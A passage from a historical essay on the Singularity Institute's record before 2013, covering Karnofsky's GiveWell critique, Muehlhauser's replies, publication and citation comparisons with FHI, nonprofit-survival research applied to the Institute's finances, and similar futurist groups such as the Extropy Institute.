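Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell began looking into the Singularity Institute in 2010 because people who followed GiveWell kept asking about it. His essay, which set off the insiders' argument in May 2012, is the most detailed outside assessment of the Institute from before 2013. He thought the dangers of AI might be a good cause for donors, but he did not trust the Institute to do much about them. The Institute's publication record up to 2010 mostly supports his assessment, though he later changed his mind about part of his argument.

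### GiveWell's first doubts

Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in June 2010 that the risks and potential benefits of AI were enormous and that he regretted how many people laughed them off, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor. That August, a reader asked in the comments how even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced the risk of human extinction. Karnofsky agreed that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of money. But none of the many proposals he had discussed had convinced him that it would do more for human survival than everyday good works, which add to the world's resources and skills.

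Karnofsky worried about falling for a "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure he could trust for the Institute. Nick Beckstead, one of the commenters, objected that people can be confident a probability is above some low threshold, such as one in a million, without knowing exactly what it is. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably place the Institute's chance of success above any threshold at all. He needed evidence that the Institute could do what it promised.

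In February 2011, Michael Vassar put Karnofsky in touch with Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program. In his notes of the interview, Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously good. He asked for patents, publications or commercial products, and suggested that the staff prove themselves in a harmless field such as speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous. They accepted that his view was fair for an outsider, and they were trying to get into academic journals. Vassar also wanted to assemble a panel of experts to assess the research on confusing subjects like diet, partly to show that the Institute's people were good at thinking.

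When asked whether more money would let them do more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. Karnofsky took this to mean that they were not yet seeking GiveWell's recommendation. Louie Helm, later the development director, objected that Murray knew too little about the Institute's plans and finances to speak for it. His objection is a fair reason for caution about the answer on funding, but Vassar and Amy Willey had both corrected the notes before Karnofsky published them. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's representatives now said they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

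### The case against the organization

GiveWell had worked mainly on international aid until it started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any kind of charity. Karnofsky (2012) explained why he still would not recommend the Institute. He used only public information and posted the essay only on LessWrong, where he expected to reach everyone who would care about it. Muehlhauser read a draft and told him that his complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or ones the Institute had never clearly answered. Muehlhauser's full response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), followed in July.

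Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and much of the Institute's other public writing but found no clear answer to his main objections. He thought this reflected poorly on the general competence of a group that wanted to alert people to the risks of AI. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and "ended up with very little". He blamed a shortage of time, money and people willing to work for nonprofit pay. Yudkowsky added that each critic thought a different solution was obvious (Kurzweil's was to merge humans with AIs), so the Institute could hardly answer them all in advance. This explains why it had not addressed Karnofsky's own proposal, but it is a poor excuse for failing to set out its basic case plainly in twelve years.

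Karnofsky proposed that developers build advanced AI as a "tool", which works out the options and displays them as Google Maps displays routes. He argued that the Institute made disaster more likely by assuming that advanced AI must be an "agent", which acts on its own conclusions. Yudkowsky answered that tools have hidden dangers too and that making either kind safe takes the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that even if several careful teams built only tools, another would build an agent.

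Karnofsky thought the Institute's research would most likely have no effect. He saw more than a 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, because nobody knew what future AI would be like. Muehlhauser replied that a Friendly AI team would not commit blindly to one approach, and that part of its job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant.

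People usually named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil to Karnofsky as supporters, but he had found no public statement of either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views. He thought, from their talks at the Summits, that they disagreed with it. Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had never tried very hard to get them. Jaan Tallinn was a better example because he endorsed the argument. The staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that Tallinn spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute it and found nobody. Karnofsky then discussed the subject with Tallinn at length and remained unconvinced.

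Karnofsky also thought the Institute had passed up chances to test itself. He considered its new strategic plan an improvement but found its goals either basic, like designing a website, or vague, like publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission and that nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next thirty years. But he admitted that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, did the same kind of forecasting and had peer-reviewed publications and major awards from that work. FHI's record weakens his defense because it shows that a group working on such distant questions could still pass tests that outsiders recognized.

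The Institute taught rationality, but Karnofsky saw no good evidence that its staff were more rational than other people. He enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he said they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the writer could play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or wealth. Without such evidence, he feared that the staff would blame rejection on their critics' poor reasoning, and would hire and listen to people who already agreed with them.

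Muehlhauser replied that psychologists have found that rationality only weakly predicts success in life, so a lack of riches proved little. He believed the staff were more rational than most people but conceded that they had often overestimated themselves, and that the leaders had been "pretty irrational" about building an organization. His point about weak prediction partly answers the charge, but if better reasoning has little effect on what people achieve, the Institute's program of training people to reason is a less promising way to protect humanity.

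It seemed to Karnofsky that the staff spent most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books instead of AI research. Muehlhauser replied that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute had to build a movement to find them. Donors and researchers did come through LessWrong, which partly supports his argument. But his answer also meant that supporters had been paying for preparation for more than a decade. One reader found it unsettling to hear in 2012 that the research was still at an early stage.

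By Karnofsky's figures, the 2009 theft amounted to 22% of that year's budget. He considered it a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. Muehlhauser reported in July that the Institute had won judgments for the full amount against two former employees (earlier accounts mention one contractor) and had recovered several thousand dollars so far.

Karnofsky also praised the staff's sincerity and the new leaders' interest in openness, and offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies. Muehlhauser pointed him to three pieces totaling 13,940 words. Karnofsky thanked their writers but did not change his view, and argued that the broader the Institute made its mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

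### The advice to withhold money

Karnofsky told donors who accepted his arguments that they would do more for the Institute's mission by withholding their money than by giving it. Those determined to reduce the risk of extinction could put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants, and label it for that cause so the Institute could see what it stood to gain by improving. He did not want the Institute to lose all its funding, because he thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

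Many supporters had told Karnofsky the Institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this as another Pascal's mugging, and so did the Institute's leaders, who claimed their chance of making a large difference was not tiny. He also warned donors about survivorship bias. When people estimate a project's chances, they think of organizations they have heard of, and those tend to be the effective ones. He would therefore be wary of a group that seemed badly suited to its task, even if he shared its mission and knew of nobody else pursuing it.

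Muehlhauser pointed out that the charity holding a donor-advised fund doesn't have to spend the money as the donor wishes, though it often does. He also thought the Institute would be easier to repair than to replace, because it already had donors, supporters and years of practice in explaining a danger that sounded like science fiction. He granted that a new group could start without the Institute's bad reputation, but he thought withholding donations would delay the improvements that Karnofsky wanted.

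The Institute's income nevertheless rose by 73% in 2012. Nearly half of the increase came from a gain on asset sales, which had nothing to do with donors' opinions, and almost all of the rest came from donations. Without the asset sales, income would still have risen by 38%.

Nobody recorded why people gave more. Some of the gifts came before the essay appeared in May, and the recent reforms and the year-end match may also have helped. Muehlhauser had worried that detailed communication might cost the Institute money, because supporters give mainly out of goodwill and each statement gives them something else to disagree with. The yearly total doesn't show whether the debate raised or lowered donations.

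The advice probably had limited reach. GiveWell had never recommended the Institute, so no donations depended on its recommendation. Karnofsky addressed readers of LessWrong, many of whom already had their own opinion of the Institute, and he asked only those who accepted his arguments to act on them. The largest donors could also question the staff directly.

### Papers and citations

Karnofsky wrote that the Institute seemed to publish little per person, but he did not count its publications. Sotala (2011) had counted them the year before in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, which compared the Institute with FHI to help him decide which deserved his donations. He was then a supporter and did not join the Institute's staff until 2012.

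| Measure | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 selected journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15, including 3 talks and working papers |
| Books | 3, including two editions of one title | None listed |
| Citations | 59, for the 22 articles | 1, for all 15 papers |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
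| Groups or events given policy advice | 23 | None listed |
| Organized events | 3 academic meetings | A Summit every year, and others |
| Online | – | The Sequences; LessWrong, with over a million visitors by the end of 2010 |
| Funding | About $711,000 in 2008–09 | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

The citation counts are rough. They come from Google Scholar, which includes authors' references to their own work, and there had been little time for anyone to cite papers from 2010. One article on improving human mental abilities, online in draft since 2006, received 39 of FHI's 59 citations. But the other 21 FHI articles still had 20 in total, compared with one for everything the Institute had published.

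Money does not explain the difference. The Institute took in about $2 million from 2008 to 2010, or roughly $131,000 for each paper. FHI's report covered two years, so if its funding was the same in both, its articles and chapters cost about $25,000 each. This comparison is unfair to the Institute, which also paid for Summits, visiting fellows and software. It also counts work by several FHI researchers on subjects far from human extinction, such as John Locke's philosophy of perception. Even generous allowances for both factors would leave a wide gap.

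Sotala thought the Sequences might be more influential than all the papers from both groups, but he had no way to measure this. He judged FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI. Muehlhauser, replying as an Institute employee, called FHI's productivity incredible and described the two groups as complementary. FHI had Oxford's credibility, while the Institute could do odd things a university would not, such as recruiting mathematicians through a Harry Potter story.

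Much of the Institute's academic work appeared in edited books and at specialist conferences rather than in leading AI journals. Yudkowsky's best-known paper was a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press book that FHI's director co-edited. In 2011 the staff were submitting work to a Google-hosted conference on artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky told them their publications were in philosophy, and he doubted that philosophy was relevant.

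In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser predicted that the Institute would have more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. That December, the Institute said it had produced more than 30 research papers since its founding. This figure doesn't show whether he was right, because the Institute's lists also included work that no journal had reviewed. If the figure included the papers Sotala counted, about half the total dated from three of the Institute's first twelve years.

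### Signs of recognition

Soon after Muehlhauser became director, a reader asked him, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, how he planned to work with professors. The reader said that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. The reader also argued that if its research was as rigorous as Yudkowsky said Friendly AI required, machine learning specialists should be able to appreciate it.

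The Institute's best evidence of academic recognition was Russell and Norvig's textbook, from which students around the world learned AI. Yudkowsky said the 2009 edition gave three and a half pages to Friendly AI and the risks of AI. According to Muehlhauser, it discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, another researcher associated with the Institute, but did not mention machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field. The coverage shows that two leading researchers found the problem worth explaining, but not that they thought anyone had made progress on it.

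Tallinn gave Karnofsky another example in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on artificial general intelligence, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Looks had the technical background that Thiel lacked, although Karnofsky heard about the remark from Tallinn, who was a donor to the Institute. Tallinn himself wanted more from the research, and hoped for practical safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem with the research.

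### Later verdicts

Karnofsky kept in touch, and in October 2013 he questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy (notes in Open Philanthropy 2013). Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps drafting the descriptions on Facebook first. Muehlhauser had said in July 2012 that the Institute was especially well placed to do this. MIRI had made some progress, as the mathematician Paul Christiano was developing a result from the November 2012 workshop.

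GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, and by 2016 he took the dangers of advanced AI much more seriously. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had relied on the argument from tiny chances, so for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. He had also assumed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. As he got to know the experts better, he concluded that they had no such reasons and that no established field was the authority on the question.

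This weakens one of his 2012 criticisms. If no group of experts had studied the problem properly, their silence was weak evidence about whether the Institute was right. The point does not affect what he wrote about the theft, the vague goals or the staff's high opinion of their own reasoning.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI that year, of $500,000, despite strong reservations about the research. It compared the papers it had reviewed with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave the money partly because it thought MIRI had done good in other ways and might do so again. Its complaint about the research was much like Karnofsky's in 2011, though the papers dated from after 2013, so it was not judging the Institute's early work.

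MIRI itself became pessimistic. In December 2020 it reported that the research program it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress, and that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, no longer had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. These judgments concerned MIRI's later research and the whole field's prospects, so they do not prove that the Institute's early papers were poor. But donors before 2013 had been told that their money would help solve the alignment problem, which by MIRI's own account remains unsolved.

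### Survival, management and the quality of the work

Karnofsky asked whether the Institute deserved to survive but did not address whether it would. He hoped his essay would help the mission even if it hurt the organization. Muehlhauser agreed that the mission came first, and said that if someone founded a more effective and equally flexible group, the Institute should probably close and try to pass its donors on to that group.

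The evidence that the Institute was badly run for most of its first eleven years is strong, because its own director agreed with its critic. The implications for its research are less clear. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* observed that the Institute had ignored basic books on running a nonprofit, and wondered whether it was also ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Yudkowsky answered that managing people and finding good mathematical problems are different skills, and that he had only ever claimed the second. He had a point, but the Institute published few papers before 2011, which can't have reassured anyone who shared the commenter's worry.

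The Institute was better at identifying a problem than at solving it. Russell and Norvig described the danger in their textbook, and even the Institute's most careful critic came to think he had underrated the danger. Both could be true without the Institute having produced good research, and the reviewers of 2016 saw no contradiction in funding the Institute although its papers had disappointed them.

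The Singularity Institute's donors before 2013 seem to have made a similar choice. Karnofsky thought the lack of other groups working on the same problem was a poor reason to support a charity, but Tallinn considered it a good enough reason to give.

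## What research on nonprofit survival predicts

By the available counts, between 7% and 19% of American charities large enough to appear in the statistics close within a decade, so the Singularity Institute's survival as a legal entity from 2000 to 2013 isn't remarkable. Under the main theories of why organizations fail, it was still at risk because it was new, small and dependent on a few donors. But those theories have been poor predictors of which charities will get into trouble, and few of the charities studied were much like the Institute.

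### How often charities close

*How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019) used tax filings to follow 272,729 US public charities between 2005 and 2015. It counted a charity as dissolved if it failed to file for three years running, lost its tax exemption as a result and never regained it. By this test, 9,663 charities, or 3.5%, dissolved. Many charities were in the data for only part of the decade, so the yearly rate of 0.7% is more useful. The paper also cites three earlier counts. The last column of the table assumes that charities kept closing at the same rate for ten years.

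| Organizations | Period | Share that closed | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public charities (Lu and colleagues' sample) | 2005–2015 | 0.7% a year | 7% |
| US public charities | 1989–2000 | 2.14% a year | 19% |
| Human service nonprofits in Los Angeles County | 2002–2011 | 14% in total | about 15% |
| Social economy organizations around Montreal | 2007–2012 | 7.6% in total | about 15% |

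The two national rates differ threefold, probably in part because the researchers counted differently. Lu and colleagues dropped charities with missing or implausible figures, and such figures may be more common among charities about to fail. Charities that merged, finished their work or became businesses can also count as exits from the tax records.

Very small groups are the hardest to count. At the time, a charity with $25,000 or less in yearly income didn't have to file a return. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for the sector, the IRS assumed that such groups still existed until new reporting rules showed which had closed. The Institute filed from its first year, but many groups as small as it was in 2000 could have opened and closed without anyone recording it.

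At a closure rate of 2.14% a year, 76% of charities would survive the twelve and a half years from the Institute's founding to its renaming. If the Institute's youth and size had doubled the risk throughout, its chance of surviving would still have been 58%. The doubling is only an illustration, but legal survival would be surprising only if the risk were much higher than that. These figures don't measure whether a charity can keep paying its staff.

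### The handicap of being new

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". In the reprinted essay, *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000), he limits the term "organization" to bodies that work continuously for fairly specific purposes, which includes a political party but not a committee to elect one candidate.

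*Life, Death, and Zombies* (Searing 2020) summarizes his four reasons. A new organization has to bring in skills from outside, because nobody inside can teach them. It has no routines, so it works by trial and error. It has few allies to share information with it. It also has no established clients, so it must work harder to find income. The Institute had most of these problems, and it took unusually long to develop routines, still lacking a working donor database in its eleventh year.

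Later researchers disagreed about when the risk of failure is greatest. Some found a "liability of adolescence", in which the founders' first money protects an organization for a while and the risk rises as that money runs out. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, thought most studies had missed the hardest months because they drew on registers of firms that were already established. They used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business. The survey recorded the month in which each founder took steps such as writing a plan or earning the first revenue.

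Early failure was much more common than previous research had suggested. The founders' starting resources mattered less than what they did next, especially raising more money, setting up routines and gaining public recognition for the business. The Institute did well at raising money but badly at setting up routines. It also gained one kind of recognition quickly, receiving its tax exemption within nine months.

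The Institute's accounts show no sign of a protected period followed by a crisis. It reported small surpluses from 2002 to 2004, so it was living on repeated gifts rather than using up a starting fund. But Yang and Aldrich studied businesses, and relying on customers is different from relying on donors.

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied why young voluntary social service organizations were more likely to close than older ones. They found that lack of acceptance by outsiders explained it better than poor coordination among the staff. This may help explain how the Institute survived years of weak management. It had little acceptance from universities, but its funding came from donors, and enough of them accepted it to keep it going.

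Hager, Galaskiewicz and Larson (2004), in *Structural embeddedness and the liability of newness among nonprofit organizations*, tested whether ties to outside institutions and supporters explain why older nonprofits last longer. They followed nonprofits in Minneapolis–St Paul and used event history analysis, which estimates the chance of closing in each period among organizations still open. Larger nonprofits and those that depended more on private donations were less likely to close. Government money reduced the disadvantage of being young. The Institute was small and had no government funding, but its reliance on donations was an advantage according to these findings, even though it looks like a weakness in most theories.

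*To Be Experienced or to Be Innovative?* (2025), a paper on what attracts donors to nonprofit start-ups, says that few studies have examined how new nonprofits overcome their early risk of failure.

### Dependence on the people who pay

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik published the standard account of resource dependence, *The External Control of Organizations*, in 1978. They argued that people who supply something an organization needs gain influence over it. Their influence is greatest when the organization can't do without the resource, the supplier is free to withhold it, and few others can supply it.

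Nonprofit researchers often use a narrower version of the idea. Searing writes that an organization that relies too heavily on one type of income exposes itself to shocks. She cites research from the early 1990s that found that individual gifts and foundation grants were highly volatile.

The Institute's donors met all three of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, so the theory predicts that they would gain power. Three donors did gain power when they joined the board after the 2009 theft.

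The theory is mainly about control and doesn't imply that a dependent organization will close. A donor who sits on the board can do a lot of damage by leaving, but is also better placed to notice trouble and has more reason to help. The narrower version of the theory treats the Institute's few donors as a danger, while the original allows that they may have kept it going.

### Vulnerability in the accounts

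In 1991 Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed a way to identify financially vulnerable nonprofits from their tax returns. They defined a nonprofit as vulnerable if it would probably have to cut its services immediately after a financial shock. *Non‐profit vulnerability*, a later study, gives the loss of a major donor as an example of such a shock.

*Assessing Financial Vulnerability in the Nonprofit Sector* (Keating, Fischer and colleagues, 2005) gives formulas for the four ratios that Tuckman and Chang used. The Institute's 2011 ratios come from ProPublica's figures, which don't separate administrative costs.

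| Ratio | Formula | Warning sign | Institute in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity ratio | Net assets ÷ income | Low | 0.45 |
| Revenue concentration | Sum of the squared share of each type of income | High | 0.58 |
| Administrative cost ratio | Administrative costs ÷ income | Low | – |
| Surplus margin | Surplus ÷ income | Low | –1% |

Low administrative costs are a warning sign because a charity with a large office can cut that before it cuts services.

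For the concentration index, Keating and colleagues sort income into donations, earned income and investment income. In 2011 the Institute received 70% of its income from donations, 30% from the Summit and other programs, and $11 from investments. The index is the sum of the squared shares, so the Institute's was 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. The index ranges from 0.33 for a charity with three equal sources to 1 for a charity with only one.

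Tuckman and Chang calculated the ratios for 4,730 tax returns from 1983 and divided the charities into fifths on each ratio. They called a charity "at risk" if it was in the worst fifth on one ratio, and "severely at risk" if it was in the worst fifth on all four. They didn't check whether the at-risk charities later got into trouble.

The Institute ran a small deficit in 2011, while the median charity in Keating and colleagues' data had a surplus of 6%. But 2011 was the Institute's weakest year of the four for which the figures are available.

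| Year | Revenue concentration | Equity ratio | Surplus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 30% |
| 2011 | 0.58 | 0.45 | –1% |
| 2012 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 20% |
| 2013 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 59% |

By this index, the Institute's income was most varied in 2012, mainly because the gain on asset sales counts as investment income. That gain probably came from selling the Summit, which had supplied most of the Institute's earned income. Its score improved even though it was giving up one of its two main sources of income. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2024, when MIRI scored 0.49 because its donations had shrunk so far that investment income and asset sales exceeded them.

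A more serious flaw is that the index treats all donations as one source. The Institute would have scored 0.58 in 2011 whether one person had given the whole $664,211 or a thousand people had given $664 each, even though a single donor could have ended it by deciding to stop giving. If each donor counted as a separate source, the score would still be 0.58 with one donor but only 0.09 with a thousand.

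If the three large gifts of 2007 made up at least half of that year's donations, a concentration index calculated from individual donors would be between 0.09 and 0.35, depending on how much everyone else gave. That is as concentrated as having between three and eleven equal donors. Large studies can't calculate this index because charities rarely publish what each person gave.

### How well the ratios predict trouble

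Keating and colleagues tested the ratios on 290,579 yearly filings from 1999 and 2000. They looked for charities that owed more than they owned, and for those whose net assets, income or program spending fell by at least 25% in a year. In a typical year, 14.4% of charities lost at least a quarter of their net assets and 12.7% lost at least a quarter of their income, so charities usually survive a bad year.

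The concentration index was only weakly correlated with insolvency (0.09) and with a sharp fall in net assets (0.08). Tuckman and Chang's ratios predicted insolvency no better than assuming that no charity would become insolvent, which was right about 98% of the time. James Ohlson's model, designed for business bankruptcies, did better but still missed most of the failures. Keating and colleagues tested three existing models and advised against using any of them to predict default.

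*Nonprofit Financial Vulnerability*, a later comparison, found instead that Tuckman and Chang's model predicted best, and that a shortened version did better still. The best of several models can still predict poorly for a single charity, so this result doesn't make the ratios a reliable forecast for the Institute.

Studies of actual closures also disagree about which ratios matter. In *Predicting Organizational Mortality*, Park, Shon and Lu found that nonprofits with higher solvency, profitability and margins were less likely to dissolve, but those with more liquidity, or ready cash, were not. Lu and colleagues found that operating margins had no significant effect, but that charities with more debt were more likely to dissolve. The Institute owed almost nothing, so it looks safe by either study's measure of debt.

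### Varied income and concentrated income

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* illustrates the argument for varied income with an example. A charity that lives on a single government contract may be "sunk" if the contract ends, while one that gets half its money from private grants would be badly hurt but could recover.

Lu and colleagues found some support for this. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each feature of a charity raises or lowers its risk of dissolving while holding the other measured features constant. Charities with more varied income were less likely to dissolve. Charities that earned over half their income from fees had a 6.24% lower risk than the rest. This difference is small and would reduce a yearly closure rate of 2.14% to 2.0%.

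Other studies are less favorable to earned or varied income. Hager and colleagues found that earned income made no significant difference to closure. Keating and colleagues found that charities with more earned income were less likely to suffer a sudden loss of income but more likely to become insolvent. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covered 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that varied income harmed their finances.

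One explanation is that each source of income takes work. A charity that concentrates on government contracts or grants can hire people who know how to win them, and several studies have found that specialized nonprofits grow faster. Lu and colleagues conclude from earlier research that varied income tends to make a nonprofit steadier but slows its growth. But *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested the idea, borrowed from investment theory, that a charity must accept lower expected income in return for stability, and found that this trade-off shouldn't be taken for granted.

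The charities in all of these studies chose their own sources of income. A stable charity may find it easier to add a second source, so the stability may have come first. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations.

The Institute fits the argument for specialization fairly well. Its concentration index rose from 0.45 to 0.65 after it sold the Summit, and its donations kept growing, though the sale may not have caused this. The Institute had spent years learning to raise money from a particular group of people and had much less practice at making money from a conference. After 2013, a large reserve protected it, rather than a variety of funding sources.

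### What the studies would have predicted for the Institute

A researcher who applied these findings in 2004 would have given the Institute a higher than average chance of closing, because it was four years old and tiny, and its income came from a few people. By 2011 the forecast would have been better, because the Institute was older and larger and had almost no debt.

Lu and colleagues found that a charity's risk of closing falls as it spends more on pay and fundraising, up to about 26% of its budget, and then rises. They appear to have counted pay only for officers and key employees. By that measure, the early Institute, which relied on volunteers, was probably spending too little. By 2011 officers' pay was 31% of its spending, slightly above the safest level, and in 2012 it was 18%.

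It is harder to judge whether the Institute's location helped it survive. Lu and colleagues found that charities were more likely to survive in richer counties and less likely to survive in counties with many other nonprofits. Lee and Sullivan, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Human Service Nonprofit Dissolution*, reached similar conclusions about US human service groups from 2007 to 2018. The Bay Area is rich and has many nonprofits. But a local food bank was hardly competing with the Institute for donors who worried about AI, so the area's wealth probably mattered much more to the Institute than the number of charities nearby.

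A related theory links an organization's risk of closing to the number of organizations of its type. When there are very few, outsiders don't take them seriously and they struggle to find resources, so many close. As their number grows, they gain acceptance and fewer close, until there are too many for the money available and closures rise again. The Institute was almost alone in its field for most of this period, so the theory predicts a high risk of closure. It did have trouble being taken seriously. But Tallinn and some other donors gave partly because nobody else was doing the work, an advantage the theory doesn't account for.

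### Why the averages may not fit a research group

Most of the charities in these studies provide services. In Lu and colleagues' data, 57% of the yearly records come from organizations that earned more than half their income from fees. A clinic that loses a quarter of its income has to turn patients away, and it may then lose the fees or contracts that depended on them. The Institute had no patients, so if money was short it could put off a paper or a workshop, and few outsiders would have noticed. An immediate cut in services, which is how Tuckman and Chang define vulnerability, is therefore less dangerous for a research group than for a clinic.

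The usual warning signs can also be misleading. If MIRI's program spending fell about as much as its total spending in 2013, Keating and colleagues' method would have classified that year as one of distress, even though MIRI's reserve grew.

Some nonprofits close because they have succeeded or because events have made their purpose obsolete. Searing interviewed people from eight small mental health nonprofits in New York State, some open and some closed, and found that those with missions tied to a particular regulation were especially likely to end this way, though some then took on a new purpose. The Institute's goal was too distant to reach within a few years, and nothing that happened before 2013 made the work pointless to its donors, so it avoided this common cause of closure.

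Searing also found that conflict inside a nonprofit was especially harmful, while conflict with an outsider tended to unite it. Eight cases can't establish a general rule, but they provide evidence that tax returns don't contain. In 2012, during a dispute started by an outside critic, the Institute's staff argued in public about its past management but continued to work together.

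## How similar organizations fared

The Singularity Institute belonged to a circle of small futurist groups. Of four comparable groups, two later closed. The Extropy Institute, whose mailing list had brought Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins together, shut itself down in 2006, and the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) are still active. All four lasted longer than the twelve and a half years between the Singularity Institute's founding and its renaming, so its survival as a legal entity until 2013 was ordinary among these groups, though it was less common to pay several full-time staff without a university's backing.

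### Choosing the cases

The four groups all studied or promoted radical new technology, shared people or ideas with the Singularity Institute, and were active for at least part of 2000–2013. Each has public accounts or a well-documented end. The selection deliberately includes both groups that closed and groups that survived, so it can't be used to estimate how often such groups close. It leaves out Ben Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which came from the same circle, and adding them could change the results.

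The table's figures for Foresight and IEET come from ProPublica's tax data pages *The Foresight Institute* and *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*. A dash marks missing information.

| | Singularity Institute | Extropy Institute | Foresight Institute | IEET | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2000 | 1990 | 1986 | 2004 | 2005 |
| Yearly budget | $955,744 (2011) | – | $155,161 (2011) | $36,496 (2011) | About $711,000 (2008–09) |
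| Paid staff | Several | – | No employees in 2013; one part-time officer | No paid officers in 2020 | Three researchers at first, many more later |
| Main funders | A few large donors; the Summit | Partly its members | Donors; some conference income | Donors | James Martin, then foundations and large donors |
| Founders' role | Yudkowsky stayed as researcher | More was president for years | Two of three founders still held posts in 2013 | Hughes was still the unpaid director in 2025 | Bostrom was director throughout |
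| Change of aim | From building AI to making it safe | From a philosophy to a policy principle | From nanotechnology to many technologies | – | From human enhancement to AI and other dangers |
| Outcome | Active, as MIRI | Closed by its board, 2006 | Active | Active | Closed by Oxford, 2024 |

### The Extropy Institute's two explanations

Max More and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute to develop and spread transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It held five conferences and ran well-known mailing lists. On 3 May 2006 its president, Vita-More, told members in *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The website would become a library, and the leaders would promote More's Proactionary Principle, which Reason's *Extropy Institute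 Closes* described as the opposite of the precautionary principle in policy.

Cordeiro, a board member, later repeated in *The Principles of Extropy* that the mission was essentially complete, but he also wrote that the organization had "little financial support" and was too far ahead of its time.

Extropy had shown signs of trouble earlier. In *ExI memberships*, an undated message, More offered dissatisfied members another year and said he wanted an organization that did "not depend so much on me". In *EXI*, an appeal from 2002 or before, he asked members to send criticism and ended, "Tell us how to please you." These messages fit Cordeiro's account, but they don't prove that Extropy was failing, since most organizations would like more support from their members.

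Some supporters did believe the Extropy Institute's work was done. In *Chapter's End* (2006), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, the writer recalls privately telling More and Vita-More some time earlier that the institute had "essentially achieved its original goals". Radical life extension had moved from small forums to the evening news, and other groups were raising money for research. But the writer also thought the institute had effectively ended a few years before the announcement, when it became clear that it would not try to expand as Foresight had.

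Both explanations are probably true. An organization that wants to spread ideas can reasonably stop once other people are spreading them. But Extropy's leaders already had a new cause and could have pursued it under the old name, as the Singularity Institute did when it changed its aims. With plenty of money, the board would have had less reason to close the organization. Three months earlier, Peter Thiel had put up his first $100,000 in matching funds for the Singularity Institute, and Extropy's closing letter mentions no comparable donor.

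After the Extropy Institute closed, its board members went on promoting transhumanism separately, according to Cordeiro. By then the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded in 1998, was doing similar work. In May 2006, a sympathetic blogger wrote in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* that the group was "declaring 'victory'".

### Surviving on very little

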